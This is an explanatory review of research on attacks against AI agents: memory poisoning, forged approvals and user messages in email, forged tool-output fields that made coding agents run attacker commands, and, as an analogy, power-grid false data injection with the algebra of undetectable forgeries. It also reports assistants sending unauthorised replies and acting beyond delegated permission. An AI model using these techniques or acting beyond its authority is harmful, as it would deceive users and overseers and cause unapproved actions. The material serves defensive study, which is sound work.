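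The researchers sent 101 poisoned questions to each of two models. With GPT-4o mini, the defence rejected all 23 records that reached it, which kept out poisoned records but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. The same model ran the agent and helped to judge its records, so a claim it accepted as the agent was likely to pass its review too. The 54 records also contained a keyword that the defence's input filter was supposed to look for, and the researchers don't explain why the filter didn't block them.

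The trust score also falls as a record ages, on the assumption that old information is more often wrong. This makes the newest record the most trusted, and Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a false record just before the victim sends a query.

As a simpler check, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen users' questions for signs of MINJA. With instructions written for the health-record agent, GPT-4o caught 261 of 270 attack questions to that agent but none of the 225 to the other two. With general instructions, it caught some attacks on every agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about one set of health records.

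Retraining the model gave the best results. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of memory injection, and the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test used single-step tasks and attacks that had not been adapted to the retrained model. Zhan and colleagues found that labelling each note with its source's authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that merging had caused. Such a label can stop a web page from changing a supplier's address, but it doesn't show whether the address is genuine.

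Criminals don't seem to use memory poisoning widely yet. David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that most demonstrations come from researchers. He recommends having a person approve payments and other irreversible actions. In the supplier case, that person would need to check the address against something other than the agent's memory.

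### Summaries and the record of what passed between steps

Agents also write notes to themselves during a single long task. When the context fills up, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called *compaction*. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), cited by Shah and Kathrotia, found that summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. A summary could drop an instruction to phone before paying a new account but keep the false address. An attacker can trigger compaction sooner with a very long document that fills the context. Extracting the user's constraints separately and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them.

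Shah and Kathrotia propose auditing every transfer of information, such as from a web page into the context, from the context into a summary or memory, or from one agent to another. At each of eight such transfers, the software around the model records what went in, what came out, where it came from and which checks it passed. Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected. The agent can't edit the records. After a payment to the false supplier, an auditor could trace the address from the payment back to the note, and from the note to the web page.

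Shah and Kathrotia tested a prototype on 240 staged runs, half of them with a deliberate fault. The full records exposed 118 of the 120 faults with no false alarms, whereas a log of tool calls alone exposed 20. Most of the checks compare identifiers and need no language model, and they typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. But the researchers chose the faults themselves, and the records were built to expose all six kinds, such as lost constraints and reused approvals. None was simply a false statement from a correctly recorded source. They acknowledge that checking whether a new note is true remains an open problem for office and web tasks.

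The source label itself needs protection. In an earlier experiment, one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check should have flagged, because it relied on the text's own claim about its origin. The software has to assign the label when a tool returns its result. It also has to keep the original conversation for as long as any note drawn from it survives, so if an agent stores a supplier's address for ten years, the conversation that the address came from must be kept for ten years too.

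## Power-grid sensors and the consistency check that forged data passes

A system can test a doubtful fact by checking whether it agrees with everything else the system has read. Power-grid control centres have long checked meter readings this way, without a language model. Their check is simple enough that a few lines of algebra show which forgeries it cannot detect.

A control centre can't measure everything on its grid, and its meters have small errors, so it runs *state estimation*, a calculation that finds the state of the grid that best fits the readings. Operators use the estimate to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed, and they may change a power station's output in response. A false estimate can lead them to cut power unnecessarily or leave an overload in place.

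### Estimating the state and testing the fit

The simplest model is linear:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $x$ holds the $n$ unknown state variables, $z$ the $m$ meter readings, and $e$ the meters' errors. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state. The state variables are voltage *phase angles*, which describe how far the alternating voltage at one place runs ahead of the voltage at another. The power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends, so $H$ depends on which lines are connected and their electrical properties. Engineers call this the DC model, although the grid carries alternating current.

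Take three substations joined in a triangle by identical lines. Substation 0 has an angle of zero, and the other two have the unknown angles $x_1$ and $x_2$. In suitable units, the flow from 1 to 0 is $x_1$, the flow from 2 to 0 is $x_2$, and the flow from 1 to 2 is $x_1 - x_2$. With one meter on each line,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two readings would be enough to find two unknowns, so the third provides a check. Apart from meter errors, the first reading must equal the sum of the other two.

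The software chooses the estimate $\hat{x}$ that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the readings and the fitted values $H\hat{x}$. If all the meters are equally accurate, this *least-squares* estimate is

$$\hat{x} = (H^T H)^{-1} H^T z$$

which for the triangle gives $\hat{x}_1 = (2z_1 + z_2 + z_3)/3$ and $\hat{x}_2 = (z_1 + 2z_2 - z_3)/3$. The remaining gaps form the *residual*, $r = z - H\hat{x}$. The software raises an alarm if the residual's length $\|r\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which the operator sets according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

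Suppose the true state is (5, 3). Perfect meters would read 5, 3 and 2, but the real ones read 5.2, 3.0 and 1.9. The estimate is (5.1, 3.1), and the residual has a length of 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, there is no alarm. (That threshold would give about one false alarm in 20 if the meter errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25.)

The alarm is a proxy-based rule. The software can't observe whether a reading is honest, so it tests whether the readings agree.

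### A forgery that leaves the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can make false readings agree. The attacker picks an error $c$ to introduce into the estimate and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$(H^T H)^{-1} H^T (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + (H^T H)^{-1} H^T H c = \hat{x} + c$$

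and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The estimate has moved by exactly $c$, and the residual is unchanged. This holds for any $c$, however large, and also when the software gives more weight to the more accurate meters.

In the triangle, an attacker who wants to raise $x_1$ by 3 chooses $c = (3, 0)$, so $a = (3, 0, 3)$. The table compares this attack with one that changes only the first meter.

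| | Honest readings | Meter 1 forged | Meters 1 and 3 forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 5.2, 3.0, 1.9 | 8.2, 3.0, 1.9 | 8.2, 3.0, 4.9 |
| Estimate | 5.1, 3.1 | 7.1, 4.1 | 8.1, 3.1 |
| Residual | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 1.1, −1.1, −1.1 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Length of residual | 0.17 | 1.91 | 0.17 |
| Alarm | No | Yes | No |

If the line from 1 to 0 can safely carry 7 units, the operators now see an overload that doesn't exist. An attacker could also hide a real overload by subtracting 3 when the line is carrying 8. Lowering the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to flag the forged readings would also flag the genuine ones.

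Engineers already had methods for finding groups of bad readings that support one another. But according to Liu and colleagues, all of those methods rely on the same residual test to detect that something is wrong. The test uses only the readings and $H$, as the estimate does, so it provides no independent check against a consistent forgery.

The attacker has to know $H$, or at least the parts that concern the chosen meters. He also has to change the readings before the estimator uses them, by tampering with the meters, their communication links or the computers that store the data. He doesn't need to know the state of the grid, because $Hc$ doesn't depend on the original readings.

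The attacker may not need many meters either. In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that controlling any set of more than $m - n$ meters is enough to introduce some error. In the triangle, $m - n = 1$, so any two meters are enough. On a standard test grid with 300 *buses* (connection points such as substations) and 1,122 meters, randomly chosen sets nearly always worked once they contained more than about 40% of the meters. An attacker who could choose which meters to control needed only four, because each meter depends on just a few neighbouring state variables and one variable affected only four meters.

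Falsifying a chosen variable takes more work. The attacker typically needed to control about ten meters, and always fewer than 40, to give one variable on that grid a specific false value without changing the others.

### Protecting enough meters to determine the state

Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, found that the operator can detect these attacks by protecting a set of *basic measurements*, meaning those from just enough meters to determine the state. They also proved that this protection is necessary unless the operator can independently verify some of the state variables.

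If the operator of the triangle protects the first two meters, the attacker can't change $z_1$ or $z_2$, so the first two entries of $a = Hc$ must be zero. Those entries are $c_1$ and $c_2$, so $c = 0$ and the estimate doesn't change. Protecting any other pair of meters would also work, but protecting one meter is not enough. If the operator protects only the third, the attacker can choose $c = (3, 3)$, which adds 3 to the first two readings and nothing to the third.

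The attacker can still forge the unprotected meter, but now the forgery changes the residual. With the honest readings above, he could add almost 1.2 to the third reading without setting off the alarm, which would shift each angle by about 0.4. Liu and colleagues call attacks that use this tolerance *generalized* false data injection. Protecting a basic set limits the error these attacks can cause but does not remove it.

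The main drawback is cost. Bi and Zhang (2013) point out in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* that a basic set contains as many meters as there are state variables, which can mean several hundred on a large grid. Each meter may need guards, cameras or a tamper-proof connection. Bi and Zhang therefore propose securing the most important state variables first, with as few meters as possible. As with the full set, a variable is safe from undetectable attacks exactly when the protected meters determine its value. In the triangle, protecting the first meter secures $x_1$ but leaves $x_2$ exposed. Their approximate method found a near-optimal set for a 300-bus grid in seconds, while an exact search could take days.

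### How many forged meters an estimator can tolerate

Protection requires the operator to know which meters are safe. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied what can be estimated when the operator knows only that the attacker controls at most $q$ of the $p$ sensors. The attacker may choose which sensors to control and make them report any values.

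When an attacker can forge the readings of up to $q$ sensors, the estimator can always recover the true state from a single set of readings if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors. If two states differ on only $2q$ sensors, the attacker can forge half of those sensors' readings to match the second state while the grid is in the first. The readings then look the same as if the grid were in the second state and the attacker had forged the other half.

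The triangle fails this test even for $q = 1$, because changing $x_1$ alone affects only two meters. Ignoring meter errors, suppose the readings are 8, 3 and 2. The state could be (5, 3) with the first meter forged, (8, 6) with the second forged, or (8, 3) with the third forged. The alarm can detect that something is wrong, but the operator can't tell which meter to discard.

A fourth meter solves this. If it measures the total power arriving at substation 0, it adds the row (1, 1) to $H$, and any change of state affects at least three meters. In the true state (5, 3), the fourth meter reads 8. If the four readings are 8, 3, 2 and 8, only the state (5, 3) fits three of them, so the first reading must be false. But if the attacker also forges the third reading, the readings become 8, 3, 5 and 8. The simplest explanation is then the state (8, 3) with a fault in the fourth meter, so the estimator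 would accept both forgeries and discard the correct fourth reading.

Fawzi and colleagues extend the condition to readings over $T$ time steps, using a matrix $A$ that describes how the state changes from one step to the next and a matrix $C$ that plays the role of $H$. The estimator can correct $q$ forged sensors if and only if, for every nonzero vector $v$,

$$|\operatorname{supp}(Cv) \cup \operatorname{supp}(CAv) \cup \dots \cup \operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}v)| > 2q$$

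where $\operatorname{supp}$ lists the sensors on which a difference $v$ between two initial states would show. More time can help, because a difference that a sensor misses at one step may reach it at the next. But $q$ must always be less than $p/2$. For almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, the estimator can tolerate any number of forged sensors below half once it has as many time steps as state variables. Systems that combine retrieved documents can use a similar assumption, that an attacker has poisoned only a limited number of them.

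The result assumes that the operator knows $A$ and $C$ exactly, that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, and that honest sensors make no errors. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) relaxes the last assumption by giving guarantees that allow for sensor noise. Finding the smallest set of forged sensors that explains the readings is too slow for large systems, so Fawzi and colleagues use a faster approximation that can tolerate fewer forgeries.

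They tested the approximation on a simulated 14-bus grid with 35 sensors. It recovered the state in all 200 runs for each number of forged sensors up to four, and in more than 90% of runs for up to twelve. However, they chose the forged sensors at random, while an attacker would look for the most damaging combination. They also exempted one sensor from forgery, which measures a generator's rotor angle, because the state can't be determined without it. By their own condition, an attacker who can forge any sensor needs only that one, so the grid has no guaranteed tolerance to forged sensors unless the operator protects that sensor.

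### Secret line data and nonlinear grids

The most common objection to these attacks, which Liu and colleagues raise themselves, is that real attackers rarely know $H$. A grid's configuration changes with daily maintenance and unexpected failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are also in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids.

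An attacker with imperfect knowledge of the grid can still hide an error, but his mistakes limit how large it can be. Suppose he has slightly wrong data on the line between substations 1 and 2, and adds 2.7 to the third reading instead of 3. The residual rises from 0.17 to 0.35, still below the threshold, and the estimate of $x_1$ is still wrong by about 3. If he aimed for an error of 10 with the same 10% mistake, the residual would reach 0.75 and set off the alarm.

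An attacker may also be able to learn the relationships between meters from their readings. Somebody who recorded the triangle's three meters for a day would notice that the first always roughly equalled the sum of the other two, and any forgery that preserved this relationship would pass the consistency check. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) cites a "blind" attack based on principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds how measurements vary together. The attacker still has to intercept enough readings while the grid's configuration stays the same.

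Bi and Zhang (2014) based a defence on the objection, proposing that operators keep exact line data secret. This should hinder an attacker who works from stolen plans, but it may be less effective against one who can infer the missing relationships from recorded readings.

Another objection is that real grids are nonlinear. A more accurate model replaces $Hx$ with a function $h(x)$, and Liu and colleagues accept that attacks designed for the linear model may have limited effect on large grids. But the same cancellation works if the attacker adds $a = h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$:

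$$z + a - h(\hat{x} + c) = z - h(\hat{x})$$

At the false state $\hat{x} + c$, the residual is the same as it was for the estimate from the unaltered data. An estimator that finds the best fit therefore produces a residual no larger than before, and no alarm goes off. The attack is harder than in the linear case because $a$ now depends on the current state, which the attacker has to estimate.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 attack by Sandberg and others that falsifies one power flow in the nonlinear model and needs less knowledge of the system than the Liu team's own targeted attacks. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) addresses both objections at once. Bi and Zhang cite an experiment in which false data biased the estimate produced by modern control-centre software by more than 50% of the normal value without triggering the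 alarm.

Control-centre staff usually take part in decisions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that experienced operators might notice something odd. In the triangle, operators would need information from outside the meter data. For example, they could phone the power station at substation 1 and learn that it was sending out 7 units while the forged readings showed 13.

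## Forged approvals and the limit on what any rule can tell apart

In the triangle of power lines, forged readings passed the consistency check because a grid with accurate readings but different power flows would have produced the same numbers. An email assistant has a similar problem with approvals. An employee might email a request for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The email reads the same whether or not she has. An assistant that pays whenever an email claims approval follows a proxy-based rule, so anyone who can write that claim can get the money.

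Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to show why separating instructions from data is not enough. An assistant that ignores everything in its incoming mail can't be fooled by a forged approval, but it will also ignore genuine ones. *ARGUS* (2026) calls such tasks *context-dependent* because the right next action depends on something the agent reads while working.

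### What makes a request legitimate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. In this theory, whether it is right to share information depends on the norms of the setting as well as the content. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Each norm has five parts, which the researchers apply to actions as well as information.

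| Part of the norm | Question for the assistant | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The holder of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company's |
| Type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment |
| Terms ("transmission principle") | What authority does the assistant have to act? | The department head's approval |

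An attacker can misstate any of these. A forged signature gives a false sender, and an invented company policy gives false terms. An attacker can also describe all five accurately and argue that the assistant should act anyway, perhaps because an important client will leave if nobody replies. The theory helps sort attacks and identify which part of a request needs checking, but the assistant can't use it to determine whether the department head approved the refund.

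### Emails that differ in one clause

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. One email in each pair contains a claim that the assistant already has permission to reply, and the other has a neutral clause in its place, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine.

Two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored all 8,400 emails. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen email with a false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59. These detectors look for the typical wording of injections, which the emails don't contain. A detector trained on claims of permission might recognise them, but it couldn't determine from the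 email alone whether a claim was true.

The researchers then gave the emails to two models that could send replies: Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained further to resist injections. The user asked for either a summary or replies where appropriate. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
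|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | False claim of permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies | False claim of permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

When the user wanted only a summary, the model with the extra training sent far more unauthorised replies. The false claims accounted for little of this, adding only three or four percentage points for either model. Both models' instructions allowed them to send email when appropriate, and a polite invitation was often enough to get a reply. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that SecAlign's training was designed for a simpler situation in which outside content should never lead to an action.

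SecAlign did resist the older kind of attack. Neither it nor Llama sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public competition. However, when asked to warn about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. Attack success rates don't measure this difference, or the similar pattern reported in *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), in which models often avoid obeying injected text by leaving it out of their work, even when the task requires them to deal with it.

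### Forged messages from the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to mislead with the original emails. In 150 scenarios where the user had asked only for a summary, they led it to send an unauthorised reply in one case (0.67%). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then used another copy of Sonnet 4.6 as an adaptive attacker. The attacker had three separate runs at each scenario, with up to 15 attempts per run, and a judge model explained what had gone wrong after each failure. The attack success rate rose to 96.7%.

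An original email might include a claim that somebody in the compliance department had cleared the assistant to reply, and Sonnet recognised this as an outsider's claim. In the new emails, the attacker instead quoted a forged earlier message in which the user gave permission, and Sonnet took it to be the user's own words. In one run, Sonnet accepted a forged message as genuine but declined to send an audit confirmation, because the message only gave permission for standard personnel matters. It sent the confirmation after the attacker rewrote the permission to fit the request.

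Repeated attempts explain only part of the rise. The attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, since the researchers had shown the attacker the assistant's instructions and advised it to forge messages from the user. The assistant was also easier to attack because its instructions were to send appropriate replies without asking the user first. The published examples involve routine confirmations, such as attendance at a training course, so the 96.7% doesn't measure how often a forged message would lead to a bank transfer.

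A real attacker wouldn't see the assistant's answers to its user, which the judge relied on for its advice. But he could refine his emails against his own copy of one model and then send them to people who use a different one. The best emails written against Sonnet 4.6, when reused unchanged, misled Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 89.3% and GPT-5.4 63.3%.

Some attacks used persuasion without a forged approval. The emails argued, for example, that a delay would harm the user or that everyone else had already confirmed. They rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. The rate for persuasion alone is probably lower, because the attacker model sometimes broke its rules and claimed that the user had agreed.

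### Permission that spreads to other requests

Assistants can also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to deceive them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets the assistant handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague later asks for something else. In one, a finance director allows the assistant to prepare reports for a colleague, who then asks it to approve an expense.

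With no earlier requests to go by, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of the requests that exceeded its permission, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After one to ten permitted requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so the drop was not simply due to more refusals overall. The earlier requests apparently helped them identify what the permission covered. The researchers warn that an attacker who can influence those early requests could make the permission look wider than it is.

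An assistant can also treat permission for one request as covering another in the same email. In one example from a set of 100 test cases, a company's chief lawyer lets the assistant update case records for the legal staff. A paralegal asks it to update a case and, in the same email, to tell an outside law firm that the company accepts a contract clause. GPT-5.2 sent unauthorised emails to outsiders in 65% of the test cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. These percentages depend partly on interpretation, because the user had not said that outside emails needed approval. When the user did say so, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

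Similar confusion can arise between agents. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that has authorised a draft of an event brief but not its publication, so an agent has to decide how far to trust another agent's assurance.

### When two situations look the same

A more careful model could have avoided many of these errors, but an appendix to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's revised paper proves that no rule can avoid all errors, however capable the model that applies it.

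Let $w$ be a state of the world, such as one in which the department head has approved the refund, and let $a$ be an action, such as paying it. With a set of checks $V$, the assistant observes

$$O_V(w) = (z_V(w), u_V(w))$$

In state $w$, $z_V(w)$ is the information the assistant has verified, and $u_V(w)$ is everything else available to it, including the conversation, its memory and the output of its tools. A rule $\pi_V(o,a)$ gives the probability that the assistant takes action $a$ after observing $o$. The label $\text{ok}(w,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ is appropriate in state $w$ and 0 otherwise. The assistant doesn't have to know this label.

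The theorem applies to any two states $w^+$ and $w^-$ that meet three conditions:

- The action is appropriate in $w^+$ but not in $w^-$, so $\text{ok}(w^+,a)=1$ and $\text{ok}(w^-,a)=0$.
- In $w^-$, an attacker could have produced the unverified information by changing only inputs he controls, without contradicting anything the assistant has verified.
- Both states give the same observation, $O_V(w^+) = O_V(w^-) = o$.

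Then every rule satisfies

$$\underbrace{\pi_V(O_V(w^-),a)}_{\text{acts in the attack state}} + \underbrace{1-\pi_V(O_V(w^+),a)}_{\text{blocks in the legitimate state}} = 1$$

The rule depends only on the observation, so the assistant acts with the same probability $p = \pi_V(o,a)$ in both states. It is wrong with probability $p$ in the attack state and $1-p$ in the legitimate state. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. If the rule always gives the same answer to the same observation, one of them is 1.

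An assistant that pays refunds on 90% of such emails will pay 90% of the false claims and block 10% of the genuine ones. If it pays on 30%, it will pay 30% of the false claims but block 70% of the genuine ones. Changing the percentage reduces one error only by increasing the other.

How often the assistant is wrong depends on how common each of the two states is, so it is not necessarily half the time. Suppose paying a false claim costs the company €1,000, blocking a genuine one costs €20 in delay, and 1% of claims are false. Paying every claim then costs an average of €10 per claim, while blocking every claim costs €19.80. Blocking becomes cheaper once about 2% of claims are false, and an attacker who notices that the assistant always pays has a reason to send more false claims.

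One added check can separate the states. If the assistant looks up the refund in the company's approval database, it observes the email with a matching record in $w^+$ and the email without one in $w^-$. It can then pay in the first case and refuse in the second, with no errors. Even an imperfect check helps a lot. If 5% of genuine approvals are missing from the database and 1% of false claims match a record by mistake, the assistant wrongly refuses 5% of the genuine approvals and wrongly pays 1% of the false claims, so the two error probabilities add up to 6% instead of 100%.

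A check is useless if it gives the same result whether the claim is true or false. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be a man called Andy and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. The agents rightly refused to help, but they never seriously considered that the claim might be true. As Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the agents then checked by sending a question to the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over, where either Andy or an impostor would have answered that he was Andy.

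### How far the theorem reaches

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write in their abstract that an attacker can always construct a context in which a blocked request appears legitimate. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it assumes that two states give the same observation and doesn't show that every system has such a pair. A corollary extends the result to every available set of checks, but only by assuming that at least one such pair remains under each set. The theorem does not apply where the assistant can check every claim that matters.

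The researchers acknowledge this and argue that such pairs will become more common as agents become more autonomous. That is plausible for agents that deal with many strangers. But an agent with more tools can also check more claims, so greater autonomy could make such pairs either more or less common.

The experiments don't demonstrate the limit either. In the forged-message test, the user had asked only for a summary, so an assistant that accepted permission only from the user's direct instructions would have made no mistakes. This rule would inconvenience only users who really do grant permission in emails to other people. An assistant with access to the user's sent mail could reduce that inconvenience by looking for the message the user had supposedly written.

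Software can also make a checked approval and an unchecked one indistinguishable by discarding the record of which was checked. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested models that approve or refuse the actions of other agents. When a note marked a claim of authorisation as unverified, Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of risky actions. Without the mark it approved 98%, the same as when the note called the claim verified. Ordinary summaries lost the mark in 10% to 13% of cases, and shortened memory notes lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model that wrote them.

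Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data, so that the status survives when a model rewrites the text. The approving model still has to take the status into account. Mistral 7B approved every risky action even when the note marked the authorisation as unverified. Telling models to reject unverified claims worked for some, but others still approved them or began to refuse legitimate requests.

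*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a related limit for filters that rewrite a model's input. Suppose a filter $D$ leaves every safe input unchanged and turns every unsafe input $u$ into a safe one, $D(u)$. Because $D(u)$ is safe, the filter would leave it unchanged too, so $D(D(u)) = D(u)$. The model therefore receives the same text whether the original input was $u$ or $D(u)$, which means the filter can make $u$ safe only by removing the difference between the two. AIOpsShield also removes differences between inputs when it replaces visitors' text with labels, so any software that looks for attacks has to read the original logs.

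### Forged data fields

Agents often rely on the fields around a message to decide whether to trust it. For example, a tool that reads comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, returns the text of each comment with its author's name. The commenter controls the text but GitHub supplies the name, so a programmer might tell a coding agent to apply only fixes suggested by the project's maintainer.

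Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed how an attacker can forge these fields without access to GitHub. In an *agent data injection*, the attacker's text imitates the format of the tool's output, and the model mistakes part of it for trusted data. A single comment by a stranger may then look like two comments, one of them by the maintainer. If $I$ is the agent's instructions, $D_T$ its trusted data, $D_U$ its untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, the attack works when

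$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

Here $\|$ means that one text contains the other. The model responds to the attacker's text in an untrusted field almost as if it were in a trusted one. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because models often accept punctuation that a conventional parser would reject.

The researchers used this technique to make three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, run an attacker's commands. They also got the agents to accept malicious code by forging a record of the tool call that should have fetched it for review. By default, all three agents ask the user to approve commands before running them, but the explanation they showed repeated the false information. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

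In a broader test with GPT-5.2, ordinary injected commands succeeded 0.2% of the time and forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 forged-data attacks. Adding a random code that an outsider can't guess to each field name reduced their success rate to 28.7%, with little loss of usefulness. Most of the attacks that still succeeded inserted a false item into a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a false payment in a list of transactions it had to total. Strict labels that follow data through the system stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

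In these failures, the tool's output still contained the stranger's name in the correct field. A genuine comment by the maintainer would have given a different observation, so the failures are not examples of the indistinguishability theorem. The model misread the difference. Ordinary software could have avoided the error by taking the author's name directly from that field.

### Looking up the approval

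A similar remedy works for approvals and payments. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes an attack on a fictional travel agent that books a flight only after a successful payment. The agent looks for the payment in its conversation with the customer, so an attacker can plant a false payment record there and get a free ticket. Amit proposes that the booking system look up the transaction number in its own database. The system should also check that the customer and amount match the booking and that nobody has used the payment before. Otherwise, the attacker could supply the number of an old payment.

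Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that the software then carries out. European rules for remote payments already tie the payer's confirmation code to the amount and the payee.

The approver also needs to see the real action. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, an agent emails a report to the user's boss and secretly adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The researchers asked 15 language models to approve the email. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient, but all 15 refused when trusted software generated the description from the actual command.

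The accurate descriptions raised the share of the researchers' attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results may not apply to human approvers. In simulations of a human approver, attackers who sent a flood of requests still got approval 45% to 60% of the time.

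A system of record can only settle claims about facts that somebody has recorded. The approval database can show whether the department head approved a refund, but it can't show whether a client will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting today. The assistant could ask the user, but the user may be on a plane until tomorrow.

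## A gate between poisoned documents and a typed decision

A developer can limit what a misled model can do by giving it only a few options. In a *typed decision*, the model picks one option from a fixed list, and ordinary software carries it out. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, works this way. It receives a description of the situation and the list of options, and returns its choice and a probability for each option. It writes no free text, so it can't invent a command or a recipient.

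Limiting a model to a list of allowed answers doesn't ensure that it chooses the correct one. For example, a model might be allowed to close a security incident, queue it for investigation or escalate it as urgent. If it closes an incident in which somebody is stealing data, the software accepts the answer because "close" is on the list.

In *Poisoned into Action*, Wu, Chang and Yan (2026) traced false documents through retrieval and Jev's choice to the action that followed. They also tested a *gate*, a check that decides whether the software carries out an action the model has chosen.

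### Wrong choices, wrong executions and violations

The researchers built two simulated workflows. In incident response, the rules require urgent escalation if data theft is in progress or an attacker has compromised a critical machine. The model should queue other suspicious events for investigation and close only harmless ones. In document release, the model can send the original, send a sanitised copy or refuse. It must refuse anyone without an active agreement and may send restricted documents only in an approved sanitised version.

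Each task contains an invented code whose meaning the model must look up in a reference document. The attacker leaves the rules alone but supplies a false meaning for the code, to try to make the model apply the rules to the wrong facts. In one logged case, two reference entries defined the code as data theft in progress, while the attacker's glossary described such assessments as ordinary activity.

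| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | The model picks an action that the rules don't allow | It chooses to escalate a harmless event |
| Wrong execution | The software carries out a wrong choice | The harmless event goes to the urgent team |
| Security violation | The result breaks a stated safety condition | An urgent incident sits in the ordinary queue |
| Correct execution | The software carries out an allowed action | The urgent incident goes to the urgent team |

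Escalating a harmless event is a wrong execution but not a violation, because the safety condition only requires that each incident get at least the response its severity calls for. If a gate blocks the escalation, the choice is still wrong, but it is not executed.

Many tests of such models count only how often added text changes the answer, which can be misleading because some changes correct a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues reanalysed 590 earlier tasks and found that false definitions had changed 16 decisions. Ten went from right to wrong, four from wrong to right, and two from one wrong action to another. Random text had changed 11 decisions, seven of them from wrong to right.

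### One false definition in three places

For the main experiment, the researchers sent 1,659 requests to version jev-1.13.0 on 5 October 2026. They ran 20 tasks, ten from each workflow, three times each per condition, so every condition had 60 trials. They tested four kinds of text in three places: a note added to the description of the situation (the state text), an extra reference document, and the developer's own instructions. The table shows the number of wrong executions per condition.

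| Added text | State text | Appended document | Developer's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified recommendation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False definition | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Command | 0 | 0 | 3 |

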